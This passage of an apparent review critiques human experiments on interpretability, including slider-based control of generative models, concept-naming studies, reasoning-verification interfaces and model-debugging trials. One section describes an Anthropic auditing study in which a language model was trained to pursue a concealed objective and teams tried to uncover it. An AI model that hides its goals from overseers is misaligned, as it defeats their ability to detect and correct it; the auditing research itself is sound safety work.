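Researchers have run several experiments on how well people understand generative models, mostly with simpler designs than the four-arm trial described above. The experiments test three abilities: judging whether a concept's name fits, predicting what the model or part of it will do, and controlling its output. A person can have one without the others. An engineer might agree that "aromaticity" is a good name for a unit in the protein model but not know how raising it will change a sequence. Another might reach the right aromaticity by trying settings until one works, but be unable to predict what the next setting will do.

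### Matching a target with sliders

Ross and colleagues designed a task called interactive reconstruction to test how well people can control generators that build each output from a short list of numbers, called a representation. The software draws two such lists at random and generates an image from each. One image is the target. The participant sees the two images side by side and tries to make the second match the target by moving sliders, one for each number in its list. The second image changes immediately as the sliders move. A solution always exists because both images came from the same generator.

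The screen shows how closely the two images agree, as a percentage. A match requires 90% agreement for artificial data and 75% for handwritten digits. Participants may skip a target after 30 seconds without a match (45 for digits).

The main outcome is the completion rate, the share of targets that a participant matches. Ross and colleagues also recorded the time taken, the distance the sliders moved and the participant's difficulty rating from 1 to 7. They also summed the remaining difference between the images over the whole attempt, so someone who gets close quickly scores better than someone who makes little progress in the same 30 seconds, even if neither finishes.

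For comparison, other participants took a more conventional quiz. They saw an image and guessed whether one of its numbers was low, medium or high. To help them, the screen showed example images for each level, or a series of images in which only that number increased.

### Which models people could control

Ross and colleagues started with two artificial datasets, so that they knew which factors had produced the data. One contains simple shapes that vary in form, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. The other contains curves that combine a straight line with a wave:

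Height at time t = slope × t + intercept + amplitude × sin(frequency × t + phase)

For each dataset, they compared three generators with five sliders each. In the ground-truth model, each slider controls one factor. The autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and restore it, is not trained to keep the factors apart, so one slider may change size, position and form together. The variational autoencoder is trained with an extra constraint that tends to partly separate the factors.

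Ninety online workers took part, 15 for each combination of dataset and test (the quiz had two versions). Each worked with all three models in random order, which balanced the effects of practice and fatigue. For the shapes, people matched 75% of targets with the ground-truth model, 51% with the variational autoencoder and 15% with the autoencoder. For the curves, the figures were 83%, 63% and 34%.

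The quiz did not reliably distinguish the models. In one version, people answered 81% of questions about the curves correctly with the autoencoder and only 65% with the ground-truth model. This was partly because some sensible factors make bad quiz questions. A shape rotated by almost 360 degrees looks the same as one that has not rotated, but the quiz counted one as "high" and the other as "low". The autoencoder's examples for a given level also sometimes looked so alike that people could find the answer by matching pictures, without knowing what the slider controlled. In interviews, participants said they had matched pictures, and one described this as "blind trust".

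The researchers then moved to handwritten digits, for which nobody knows the true factors. They tested seven models with 105 online workers, 15 per model. One of the models, InfoGAN, is an adversarial network that learns, without labels, to separate the digit from the style of writing. Another is a variational autoencoder trained to make its dimensions statistically independent. A third is a version of that autoencoder that also learned from digit labels, so one of its controls chooses the digit.

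| Model | Dimensions | Targets matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 38% | 5.6 |
| Variational autoencoder | 5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 51% | 5.7 |
| Trained for independence | 5 | 62% | 5.0 |
| Trained for independence, with digit labels | 5 | 73% | 3.4 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 35% | 5.3 |
| Trained for independence, with digit labels | 10 | 71% | 4.4 |

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests across their experiments, so they called a difference significant only if its p-value was below 0.00011. The gap between 38% and 73% missed this threshold (p = 0.0006), but the difference in accumulated error between the same two models met it. In describing the digit study, they don't mention randomly assigning workers to models, so differences between the groups of workers could also have contributed to these differences.

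Excluding participants probably made the gap between the two models look smaller than it was. The researchers left out anyone who failed to match a single digit, which removed 58% of the people who used the ten-dimensional autoencoder but only 12% of those who used the ten-dimensional model with digit labels. If the excluded people are counted as matching nothing, the completion rates are about 15% and 62%, instead of the reported 35% and 71%. Some people failed with the labelled model only because they didn't notice the buttons for choosing a digit, which is a fault of the interface.

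### Understanding or trial and error

Participants can match a target without understanding the sliders, so a completion rate well above zero does not prove understanding. In a separate study, ten computer science students thought aloud while they worked with three of the digit models in random order. None found the autoencoder comprehensible. Several gave up on working out what its sliders meant and moved them one at a time, watching for the agreement percentage to peak. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it. Online workers still matched 38% of targets with the same autoencoder.

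Ross and colleagues argue that differences in completion rates nevertheless reflect understanding. All ten students found the model with digit labels easier to understand than the autoencoder. They could also name the labelled model's sliders, and their names often agreed. For one slider, four students independently wrote "ccw" (counterclockwise), "LR Skew", "Rotation" and "rotate", or close variants. With the five-dimensional autoencoder, only about one student in five could name a given slider. Online workers also improved most consistently between early and later targets with the ground-truth and labelled models, which suggests that they were learning how those models worked.

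Another possible explanation is that some generators are easier to search, because random moves hit the target more often when a generator can draw only a few kinds of image. The researchers argue against this by noting that the labelled model has lower reconstruction error than the version without labels, which suggests that it can reproduce a wider range of digits, yet people did better with it. The ground-truth model of the curves reproduces its data perfectly and was also the easiest to control.

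This reply doesn't deal with the digit buttons. Every student mentioned them, and choosing the right digit brings the image much closer to the target before anyone touches a slider. To find out how much people understood about the sliders, researchers could set the digit correctly in advance and compare the models again. They could also analyse the first move a participant makes with each slider. Someone who understands a slider should usually move it in the right direction, while someone who is guessing will do so about half the time. The software already records the direction of every move, so the same experiment could test prediction as well as control.

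When the models had more dimensions, users' reported understanding also fell more than their control. Students who used the labelled model with ten dimensions rated their agreement that they understood many of them at 2.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.6 for students who had five. The online workers matched nearly as many targets with ten dimensions as with five. Only five students used each size, so the drop in their ratings is a rough estimate.

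Ross and colleagues checked their task by testing whether models they had good reason to consider understandable scored better on it. Buçinca and colleagues, in the experiment with photographs of meals, checked whether a simplified task gave the same results as a realistic one. Ross and colleagues object that good decisions don't necessarily show understanding, and that a "realistic" task in a laboratory is itself a stand-in for real work. This is a fair defence of their task as a measure of understanding, but it doesn't establish that people who can match digits would make better use of a generator in their jobs.

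The task will also be hard to apply to current concept bottleneck models. The researchers warn that participants may find many tens or hundreds of sliders overwhelming. The protein model has 718 concepts, and Steerling has 33,732 named concepts. An experimenter could offer a few randomly chosen concepts at a time and fix the rest, but this would miss interactions with the fixed concepts. For text, the experimenter would also need a measure of how similar two passages are. Even with images, eight of the ten students complained that the agreement percentage did not match their own sense of similarity.

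### Earlier experiments on predictive models

Interactive reconstruction grew out of experiments on models that predict a label or a number. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied sets of if-then rules, varying the length of the rules, the number of newly defined terms and how often conditions were repeated. Participants worked out what the rules would recommend, checked a given recommendation, or said whether a change in the input would alter it. New terms slowed people down the most, followed by longer rules, while repetition mattered less. By this reasoning, a concept such as hydrophobicity may make a model simpler for a biochemist but harder for a student who has to learn the word first.

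In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The researchers randomly varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether people could see its weights. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Developers who show that users can predict a model therefore still have to test whether those users can catch its errors.

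### Asking people whether a concept fits

The human studies that accompany concept bottleneck models have mostly tested names and labels. Kulkarni and colleagues showed online workers ten generated faces at a time and asked them to click the ones that matched a concept, either "smiling" or one of the two genders. Three people judged each set, and each combination of concept and method had about 100 images.

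In one part of the study, the researchers compared the clicks with the concepts their models had assigned to the faces. People agreed with the concept bottleneck on 86% of faces for smiling and 94% for gender. In the other part, they mixed unedited faces with faces to which a model had tried to add the concept, so that workers could not simply click on everything. The table compares the success rates as judged by an automated classifier and by people.

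| Method | Smiling, classifier | Smiling, people | Female, classifier | Female, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 66% | 77% | 17% | 18% |
| Concept bottleneck, with search for a small internal change | 77% | 79% | 43% | 42% |
| Separate concept controller, with the same kind of search | 77% | 77% | 27% | 20% |

With 100 images, a success rate of 77% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so most of these differences between the classifier and people could be due to chance. The results support using the classifier to measure whether an edit worked, at least for these two concepts, which the researchers chose because they are easy to recognise. People might agree less about some of the concepts in the bird dataset, such as a bill shorter than the head.

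Kulkarni and colleagues said the study validated both interpretability and steerability, but the workers judged only finished pictures. They didn't see the concept probabilities, predict the effect of an edit or make one themselves. A model whose workings nobody understood could have produced the same pictures and received the same scores.

The workers also did not report unwanted changes, such as a different hair colour. The researchers say an unbiased human test of this would be difficult and expensive because such judgements are subjective. One such test could show people the faces before and after an edit and ask what else had changed. Some of the pairs would come from a rival method, and the participants would not know which.

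*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes two human tasks for a version of the model that classifies text. In a test of "activation faithfulness", workers saw the name of a unit's concept and the texts that activated the unit most strongly. In a test of "contribution faithfulness", they saw two models' explanations of the same text. Both tasks can expose bad explanations, but neither can establish faithfulness. For example, the texts that activate a unit most strongly may all be about sport even if the unit also responds weakly to male names in thousands of other texts. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people also can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Neither task involved predicting or controlling the model's generated text.

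### Steerling's concept names

Madsen and colleagues ran a more careful study of names for Steerling. A language model had named its concepts, and they wanted to rule out the possibility that it had given fluent names to meaningless groups of passages. They summarised each concept as a list of words that are unusually common in the passages labelled with it:

Lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

If "goalkeeper" is 20 times as common in passages labelled "sports" as in the whole collection, its lift is 20 and it will appear high on the list. The researchers excluded very rare words, which can have a high lift by chance.

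In the first phase, nine annotators saw only the word lists for 100 concepts, usually three annotators per concept. They came up with a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. The 303 ratings averaged 3.52, with 55% of them a 4 or 5, 27% a 3, and 17% a 1 or 2. Agreement was moderate. For 53% of concepts, all the annotators who saw the list agreed on whether it was coherent.

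In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well five names fitted the same lists, for 34 of the concepts. The names were Steerling's own, two that people had written in the first phase, and two distractors. One distractor was the name of a nearby concept in a library classification, and the other was the name of a different concept with a similar meaning, according to a text-comparison model. The researchers randomised the order of the names and hid where each came from. Nobody rated a name they had written.

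| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (used in Steerling) | 3.98 | 205 |
| Human annotators | 3.50 | 402 |
| Concept with a similar meaning | 2.72 | 205 |
| Nearby concept in the classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| Deliberately generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

Steerling's names received a 4 or 5 in 79% of cases, compared with 63% for the human names. In direct comparisons, a Steerling name beat a human one with probability 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66), presumably with ties split between the two. A statistical model that allowed for differences between raters, concepts and names also favoured the language model's names.

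The distractors' low scores show that the raters did not accept just any plausible phrase. The language model's lead was also larger for coherent word lists (about 0.5 points) than for incoherent ones (0.22). Madsen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was naming real patterns, since they would not expect a model that invented plausible names to do better on clearer lists.

The annotators had an advantage over the language model because they named the concepts from the same lists that the raters used, while the model worked from descriptive tags. But many of the concepts are technical, and the researchers acknowledge that the annotators may have lacked the relevant expertise, which would make the human names easier to match. A physicist might have written better names for concepts in physics.

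The researchers also reported a power analysis, a simulation of how often a study of this size would detect the difference they had found. Power was above 99% with only about 20 fully rated concepts. But the simulation adds little to the confidence intervals because it assumed an effect as large as the one observed. The researchers also note that the analysis concerns the average difference between the two kinds of name and does not validate each concept in the library.

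The sample also doesn't match the library's mix of subjects. The researchers took ten concepts from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest, so science makes up 10% of the sample but 38% of the library. In the second phase, all eight annotators rated the same 20 of the 34 concepts, so those concepts account for 160 of the 205 sets of ratings. The averages would need reweighting to estimate the quality of all 33,732 names.

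The study's main limitation as evidence about the model is that the word lists came from labelled training data. If Steerling had failed to learn the concept "sports", the word list and ratings for that concept would have been the same. Madsen and colleagues argue that the study supports their automated check on the trained model, in which a language model compares each concept's name with the tokens that the concept promotes. The study does make that check more plausible, since people can evidently recognise concepts from word lists. But the annotators did not rate the promoted tokens, or predict or steer Steerling's output. Many concepts never became active in the first automated steering tests, so a well-named concept can still be useless for steering the model.

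### Predicting when a feature responds

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested prediction more directly, using features that a sparse autoencoder had found in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Researchers usually describe such features in ordinary sentences. The team proposed a structured notation that specifies exact text, variants of a word or a category of words, and can combine these or restrict them to a context. For example, it can describe a feature as responding to any time of day followed by the exact text "p.m.".

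The participants were 24 AI specialists from the researchers' own organisation. Each person saw descriptions of six features, three in sentences and three in the structured notation, and half saw the sentences first. Nobody saw both descriptions of the same feature, so they could not use one to interpret the other. For each feature, participants wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The researchers then ran the phrases through GPT-2. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation for the near miss, so activations of 8 and 1 gave a score of 7.

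This is a good test because GPT-2 determines the score, so participants gain nothing from merely finding a description convincing. The near miss is also important because someone who thinks the "p.m." feature responds to any mention of the evening may still write a phrase that activates it, but is unlikely to know which similar phrases would not. One participant who read the sentence version made this mistake and left out "p.m.", while everyone who saw the structured version included it.

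Participants did as well or better with the structured notation on 9 of the 12 features. If the formats were equally good and there were no ties, the structured notation would still win at least 9 of 12 comparisons about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of an overall advantage. Boggust and colleagues say they aimed for qualitative insight, and their examples show how each format can fail. One sentence description included an irrelevant remark about anticipating future events, which led a participant to misjudge a phrase. The structured description "days of the week" was so brief that many people wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The sentence version prompted them to write longer phrases, which worked better.

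The researchers selected features for which both descriptions were already accurate, so the results concern the format and do not show how well people would do with typical automated descriptions. Without a group that saw only examples of text that activated each feature, the experiment also cannot show whether either kind of description is better than the examples alone. Participants predicted the activity of one internal feature, not the model's output. A person could know exactly when the "p.m." feature responds and still be unable to predict what GPT-2 will write next.

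### Questions about an explanation

Experiments on explanation interfaces often test whether people understand what is on the screen. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) introduces a web application for people who are not interpretability specialists. It offers three analyses of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. One shows how strongly each word of the prompt influenced the output, another compares the prompt with known types of task, and the third traces the internal features involved in producing an answer. A second AI model explains each chart in plain language.

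Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models, used and rated all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Novices got 95% of the answers right on average, those with intermediate experience 98% and the most experienced 100%. The correlation between experience and score was not statistically significant (0.30, p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus concluded that the AI-written explanations had helped close the gap between novices and experts.

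The study can't support that conclusion because it had no group without the explanations, and the questions may have been easy enough to answer from the charts alone. Novices averaged 95% on nine questions, or less than half a mistake each, so experience could hardly have raised scores further. With only 18 participants, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.7, which doesn't rule out a substantial relationship. Participants also often relied on the person running the session for context, so their scores may partly reflect that help.

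The study is more useful as a guide to design. Students found the heat map of word influence harder to use than the other pages, and they preferred charts they could explore. Large diagrams of internal features overwhelmed some students. Eidt and Feldhus could test whether the application helps people understand OLMo-2 by randomly assigning students to see the charts with or without the written explanations, then asking everyone to predict how the model would respond to new prompts.

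### Control through prompts

People usually control language models by writing prompts, so a fair test of concept controls should compare them with prompting. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) describes an experiment similar to interactive reconstruction in which participants used prompts instead of sliders. A language model first rewrote a news headline in a particular style and tone. Participants then tried to get the model to produce the rewritten headline, revising their prompts as they went. They could not use any words from the rewritten headline, since otherwise they could have asked the model to repeat it.

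The model could produce each target, because it had already done so. But human raters were very satisfied with the final headline only 17% of the time, and they judged it closer to the target than the participant's first attempt only about half the time, no better than chance. Banning words from the headline made the task harder than ordinary prompting. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so current models may do better.

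Participants in this experiment could read and write the instructions without training but still had trouble getting the result they wanted. Clear names for Steerling's concepts might likewise not give people much control. Madsen and colleagues compared concept steering with prompting, using a language model as the judge. A human version could randomly assign half of the participants to use Steerling's concept controls as well as prompts, and the rest to use prompts alone. If the first group got closer to the target texts in the same time, the developers would have direct evidence that named concepts help people control the model.

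## Human experiments on finding and fixing errors

A pharmacist who notices that a language model has multiplied a dose by ten has caught an error in one output, but the model may make the same mistake for the next patient. To prevent that, somebody has to work out why the model makes the mistake, change the training data, the weights or the instructions, and check that the change worked. People call both tasks "debugging", but only the second directly tests debuggability, which concerns faults in the model. The randomised trials with the clearest measurements are about catching errors in outputs.

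### Checking written reasoning

Language models often solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. In principle, a reader can check these steps and find where an answer went wrong. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether the layout of the steps makes this easier. They took 500 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, of which 450 contained a deliberate error and 50 were correct. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, converted each solution into four formats:

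- **Plain text:** ordinary paragraphs, as a chatbot would write them.
- **Highlighted steps:** the same reasoning one step at a time, with a colour for each quantity.
- **Pseudocode:** one line per step, which the reader can play through like a program.
- **Graph:** a diagram in which boxes hold the quantities and lines show the calculations that connect them.

The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and randomly assigned each to one format. Each student judged whether each of ten solutions was correct and, if it wasn't, named the wrong step. The researchers excluded four students who averaged less than 20 seconds or more than 400 seconds per question, leaving 125.

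| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy, but they did not differ significantly from one another in verdict accuracy. No two formats differed significantly in time, although the abstract lists faster responses among the benefits. The paper also gives the same overall test statistic (13.12) for verdicts, wrong steps and time, so at least two of the three values are almost certainly copying mistakes. The pairwise comparisons have their own statistics and don't depend on the overall one.

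Nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong, so answering "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. Depending on how each group judged the correct solutions, the plain-text group must have caught between 71% and 82% of the errors, and the graph group between 84% and 95%. The graph group therefore caught more errors, but it may also have been more willing to call any solution incorrect. Each student judged only one correct solution, which gave about 31 per format, so the trial could easily have missed a rise in false alarms. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged the imbalance and explained that a balanced set covering all nine types of error would have needed 18 questions, which they thought would tire people.

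Locating the step that contains the error is better evidence. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who flagged every solution as wrong and guessed the step would be right only about 14% to 25% of the time. The graph's lead over plain text was also larger on this measure, at 19 percentage points.

It is less clear which feature produced the benefit. The interactive formats also showed the problem beside the solution and summarized the problem's key numbers, which plain text did not. A student could have caught a miscopied number from the summary without using the graph. A group given plain text and the same summary would have separated these explanations.

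The researchers also compared the formats on each type of error, such as a wrong unit or a missing step, and found no significant differences. They concluded that the benefits apply across error types. But each student saw only one error of each type, so each comparison had about 31 answers per format, and detecting a rise from 73.5% to 85.6% requires about 173 per format. The result is equally compatible with a benefit limited to a few types.

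Students' ratings of the formats only partly matched their performance. The graph received the highest ratings for understanding and for finding errors, and students who used it performed best. Highlighted steps and plain text were rated lower on both questions, even though students with highlighted steps found the incorrect step 13 percentage points more often than those with plain text. Highlighted steps received the highest ratings as a format for studying mathematics in future. Each student used only one format, so none of them compared the formats directly.

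### A format that people liked

The gap between opinion and performance was wider in a second trial. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, redesigned the reasoning itself by making the model write self-contained steps, each with a goal, the premises it relied on and a partial result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could write a correction there, and the model would keep the earlier steps and redo the rest.

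Participants worked online with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on four school mathematics problems. The model had solved two correctly and two incorrectly, so answering "correct" or "incorrect" every time would score 50%. One group saw the new format and the other saw standard reasoning. Schröppel recruited 122 people and analysed 80, after excluding those who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text from the problems or answers, which could mean they were using outside tools.

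| Measure | New format (37 people) | Standard reasoning (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, 1 to 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust, 1 to 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Correct verdicts on the model's first answers | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one mistake | 13 | 24 |
| Mistakes corrected, among those people | 36% | 60% |

Users rated the new format significantly higher for both ease of use and usefulness. Trust, verdicts and corrections did not differ significantly. Schröppel concluded that structured explanations help users feel more capable of assessing the model's reasoning. But the tests of opinion were one-sided, meaning they could detect only an improvement, while the tests of performance were two-sided. With a two-sided test, the p-value for usefulness would be about 0.09, so only ease of use would remain significant.

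The performance results are also worse for the new format than "no significant difference" suggests. The 95% confidence interval for verdicts runs from about 17 points worse to 5 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely. The comparison of corrections excludes people who never recognised a mistake, and they were more common with the new format (24 of 37) than with standard reasoning (19 of 43). Counting them as having corrected nothing lowers the averages to about 13% with the new format and 33% with standard reasoning. The p-value for that difference is about 0.01, based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors.

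These results don't prove that the new format did harm. The model had to generate the reasoning separately in each format, so the two groups read different solutions, and the mistakes in one set may have been harder to spot. Schröppel also excluded a third of the participants after the experiment had started, and a format that made people more likely to copy text would have lost more of them. But nothing in the results suggests that the format helped anyone find or correct errors, although a survey alone would have made it look successful.

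Schröppel attributes the result to the new format's length. In a separate test on the full problem set, it took an average of 1,089 tokens per problem, compared with 345 for standard reasoning. Self-contained steps have to repeat information that ordinary reasoning leaves implicit, and the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefit of the structure. The paper doesn't report how long people took, which would have helped to test this.

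Length could also explain why the two trials disagree. Zhou and colleagues changed only how the solution appeared on the screen, while Schröppel changed what the model wrote. The proportion of errors also differed. In ordinary use it would be lower than in either trial, since Llama 3.3 solved about 95% of these problems correctly. Someone who reviews mostly correct answers may read less carefully than a student who finds an error in nearly every one.

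Neither trial tested whether people understood the model. In the first, the errors came from an existing collection of faulty solutions, so they could not show how Claude reasons. In the second, Llama made the mistakes itself, but its written steps may not have matched the computation that produced the answer. Participants were doing useful proofreading, but a person can find the wrong line in a solution without learning why the model wrote it.

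### Judging whether a model is fit for use

To study faults in the model itself, researchers have to show participants evidence from many outputs or from the model's internals. In their 2022 study of hidden shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to act as reviewers of a dog-breed classifier. Some versions of the classifier relied on a planted cue, such as a text tag, and others did not. About half of the reviewers had trained a machine-learning model before.

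The researchers randomly split participants into two groups and warned only one group about possible misleading cues. Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three explanations. SmoothGrad is a heat map. TCAV scores how strongly a named concept affects the model's choice of a class. Influence functions find the training images that most affected a prediction. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

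| Explanation | Healthy model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Healthy model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues applied a strict standard, counting explanations as effective only if participants clearly rejected the faulty model, and judged them ineffective for participants who had not been warned. Among these participants, the heat map and the concept scores each lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 while leaving the healthy model at 4, so they seem to have helped a little. The training images lowered the ratings of both models equally, which would make a reviewer more cautious but no better at telling the models apart.

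Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. TCAV is limited as a way to find faults because it tests only the concepts that somebody chooses, and an engineer who doesn't suspect a text tag has no reason to include one.

A rating is also a coarse measure of detection, because it may fall when a person has found the text tag or when the heat map looks confusing. Participants gave reasons for their ratings, but they didn't have to locate the fault, and nobody tried to repair the model. The classifiers and methods are now several years old, but the design would still work for a generative model, with a sample of its outputs in place of the predictions.

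### Removing concepts and retraining

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), people's decisions did change a model. Six computer science graduate students inspected image classifiers and marked the concepts that looked irrelevant to the task. Classifiers trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds had learned to use the background as a shortcut, and those trained to tell cats from dogs had learned to use whether the scene was indoors or outdoors.

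Each student examined two kinds of concept bottleneck for each task, one with patches of training images as concepts and the other with words such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak". For each student, the researchers deleted the concepts that the student had marked and retrained the models. They measured the repair by worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the type of image that the model handles worst, such as waterbirds photographed on land. A classifier that relies on the background will do badly on those images even if its overall accuracy is high.

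| Worst-group accuracy | Birds, image patches | Birds, words | Cats and dogs, image patches | Cats and dogs, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% | 52.4% | 84.5% |
| Marked concepts deleted | 74.4% | 13.9% | 55.0% | 73.9% |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% | 53.3% | 84.4% |
| Deleted, then CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% | 57.3% | 89.3% |

Deleting the concepts made both word-based models worse, even though the students may have diagnosed the fault correctly. The researchers suggest this happened because the models had only 10 to 30 concepts and relied so heavily on the background that little was left without it. CBDebug, the retraining method guided by the students' choices, did better than the original model in all four cases, but its results for word-based bird models varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

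The study compared ways of retraining and had no group that chose concepts at random or worked without seeing them, so it can't show how much the students contributed. When GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, chose the concepts for the word-based models, CBDebug reached 58.3% for birds and 87.5% for cats and dogs, close to the results with the students' choices. This suggests that GPT-3.5 was about as useful as the graduate students for this task, at least when the suspicious concepts had names like "forest".

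The students also had an easier task than a real engineer would. The researchers told them in the instructions that the models relied on misleading cues, gave an example involving snow in the background, and added some suspicious words to the list of possible concepts. Even so, the two people who examined the same word-based model agreed only 51% of the time on average for birds and 45% for cats and dogs. Agreement was much higher for image patches (98% and 82%). A trial with one expert per model could not measure this disagreement.

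### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest equivalent for a generative model. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not readily reveal, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model.

Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it. The methods available to the successful teams included searching the training data, questioning the model and examining its internal features with sparse autoencoders.

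Keeping the objective secret was a strength because the teams could not know the fault in advance, whereas Ismail and colleagues knew where the fault was when they inspected the aromaticity weights, having damaged them themselves. The teams also had to give a specific diagnosis, which is much harder to get right by luck than a low rating for a faulty model.

But the exercise can't isolate the value of any one tool. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which one mattered. A team that used sparse autoencoders might have found the same answer by searching the data. The teams also differed in skill, and there were only four. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail for some other reason, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with restricted access.

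A trial could give every team the weights and the data, and give sparse autoencoders to a randomly chosen half of the teams. It would need many more than four teams, and preferably several models with different hidden objectives, since a tool that works well for one may be useless for another. The exercise also ended at diagnosis, so no team had to remove the objective and show that the model had stopped pursuing it.

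### A precedent from software debugging

Software engineers faced a similar question earlier with tools they had developed to rank the lines of a program by how likely each is to contain a fault, for example by checking which lines run when a test fails. Researchers usually judged them by how high the tools ranked the faulty line. This assumes that a programmer will work down the list and recognise the fault on reaching it.

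In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) gave programmers two faulty programs to debug, with or without a tool that ranks lines of code by how likely they are to be faulty. The tool did not help programmers overall, although the more skilled ones finished the easier task faster with it. Moving the faulty line higher in the ranking for one program and lower for the other had no significant effect on how well programmers did.

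This is partly because programmers often skipped between entries that fitted their own theories instead of following the list's order. Looking at the faulty line was often not enough either, because a line can seem reasonable until the reader understands what it must do for the rest of the program to work.

The same could happen with the protein model. A program could rank the model's 718 concepts by how suspicious their weights look and put aromaticity first. An engineer who opened that entry would see weights near zero but would still have to work out why, so moving aromaticity from tenth place to first would save only a little time. The experiment is 15 years old and involved conventional programs, so it is a reason to test such rankings on people but doesn't show that the rankings will fail.

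### Watching data scientists

Trials usually record whether people succeed. To learn how people use an explanation and where they go wrong, researchers often watch them instead. Kaur, Nori and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020).

They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a dataset on income from the 1994 US census. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, as careless handling of missing values might do. A model trained on this data predicted unusually high incomes for people aged 38. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored the data and the model with one of two interpretability tools and answered questions that pointed them towards each problem.

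| Problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The model used data from 1994 and might not work today | 10 |
| A few misclassified cases were too little evidence for improving the model | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 |
| The same information appeared in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary categories | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

The first two problems require common sense more than chart reading. For the four faults in the data, participants succeeded in 11 of 44 attempts (25%), even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as success. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

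The participants' comments show how they missed the fault, which a success rate alone would not. One participant saw the peak at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart had displayed the fault correctly, but the participant took it for a discovery about income. Others trusted a tool because it was popular and publicly available, even though they didn't fully understand its numbers.

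Kaur and colleagues then tested some of these impressions in a preregistered survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two tools and to either real charts or scrambled ones, which presented the least important features as the most important. If people trusted charts merely because they existed, the scrambling would have made no difference.

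People who saw scrambled charts were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable, so they paid some attention to what the charts showed. But they were no more likely to express suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, and they rated the model just as ready for use. Across the groups, about two-thirds of participants gave the model a favourable rating for deployment. Only 6% could accurately say what the score on a chart of a single prediction represented, and 2% could do so for a chart of the whole model.

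The survey, which compared two tools, offers some support for interpretable design. One tool displayed a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can read the model directly from its charts. The other, SHAP, gave post-hoc explanations of a more complex model with almost the same accuracy. People read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less mental effort. However, they did not act on what they read, and were not significantly less willing to deploy the model even when its charts were scrambled.

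### Watching people diagnose language models

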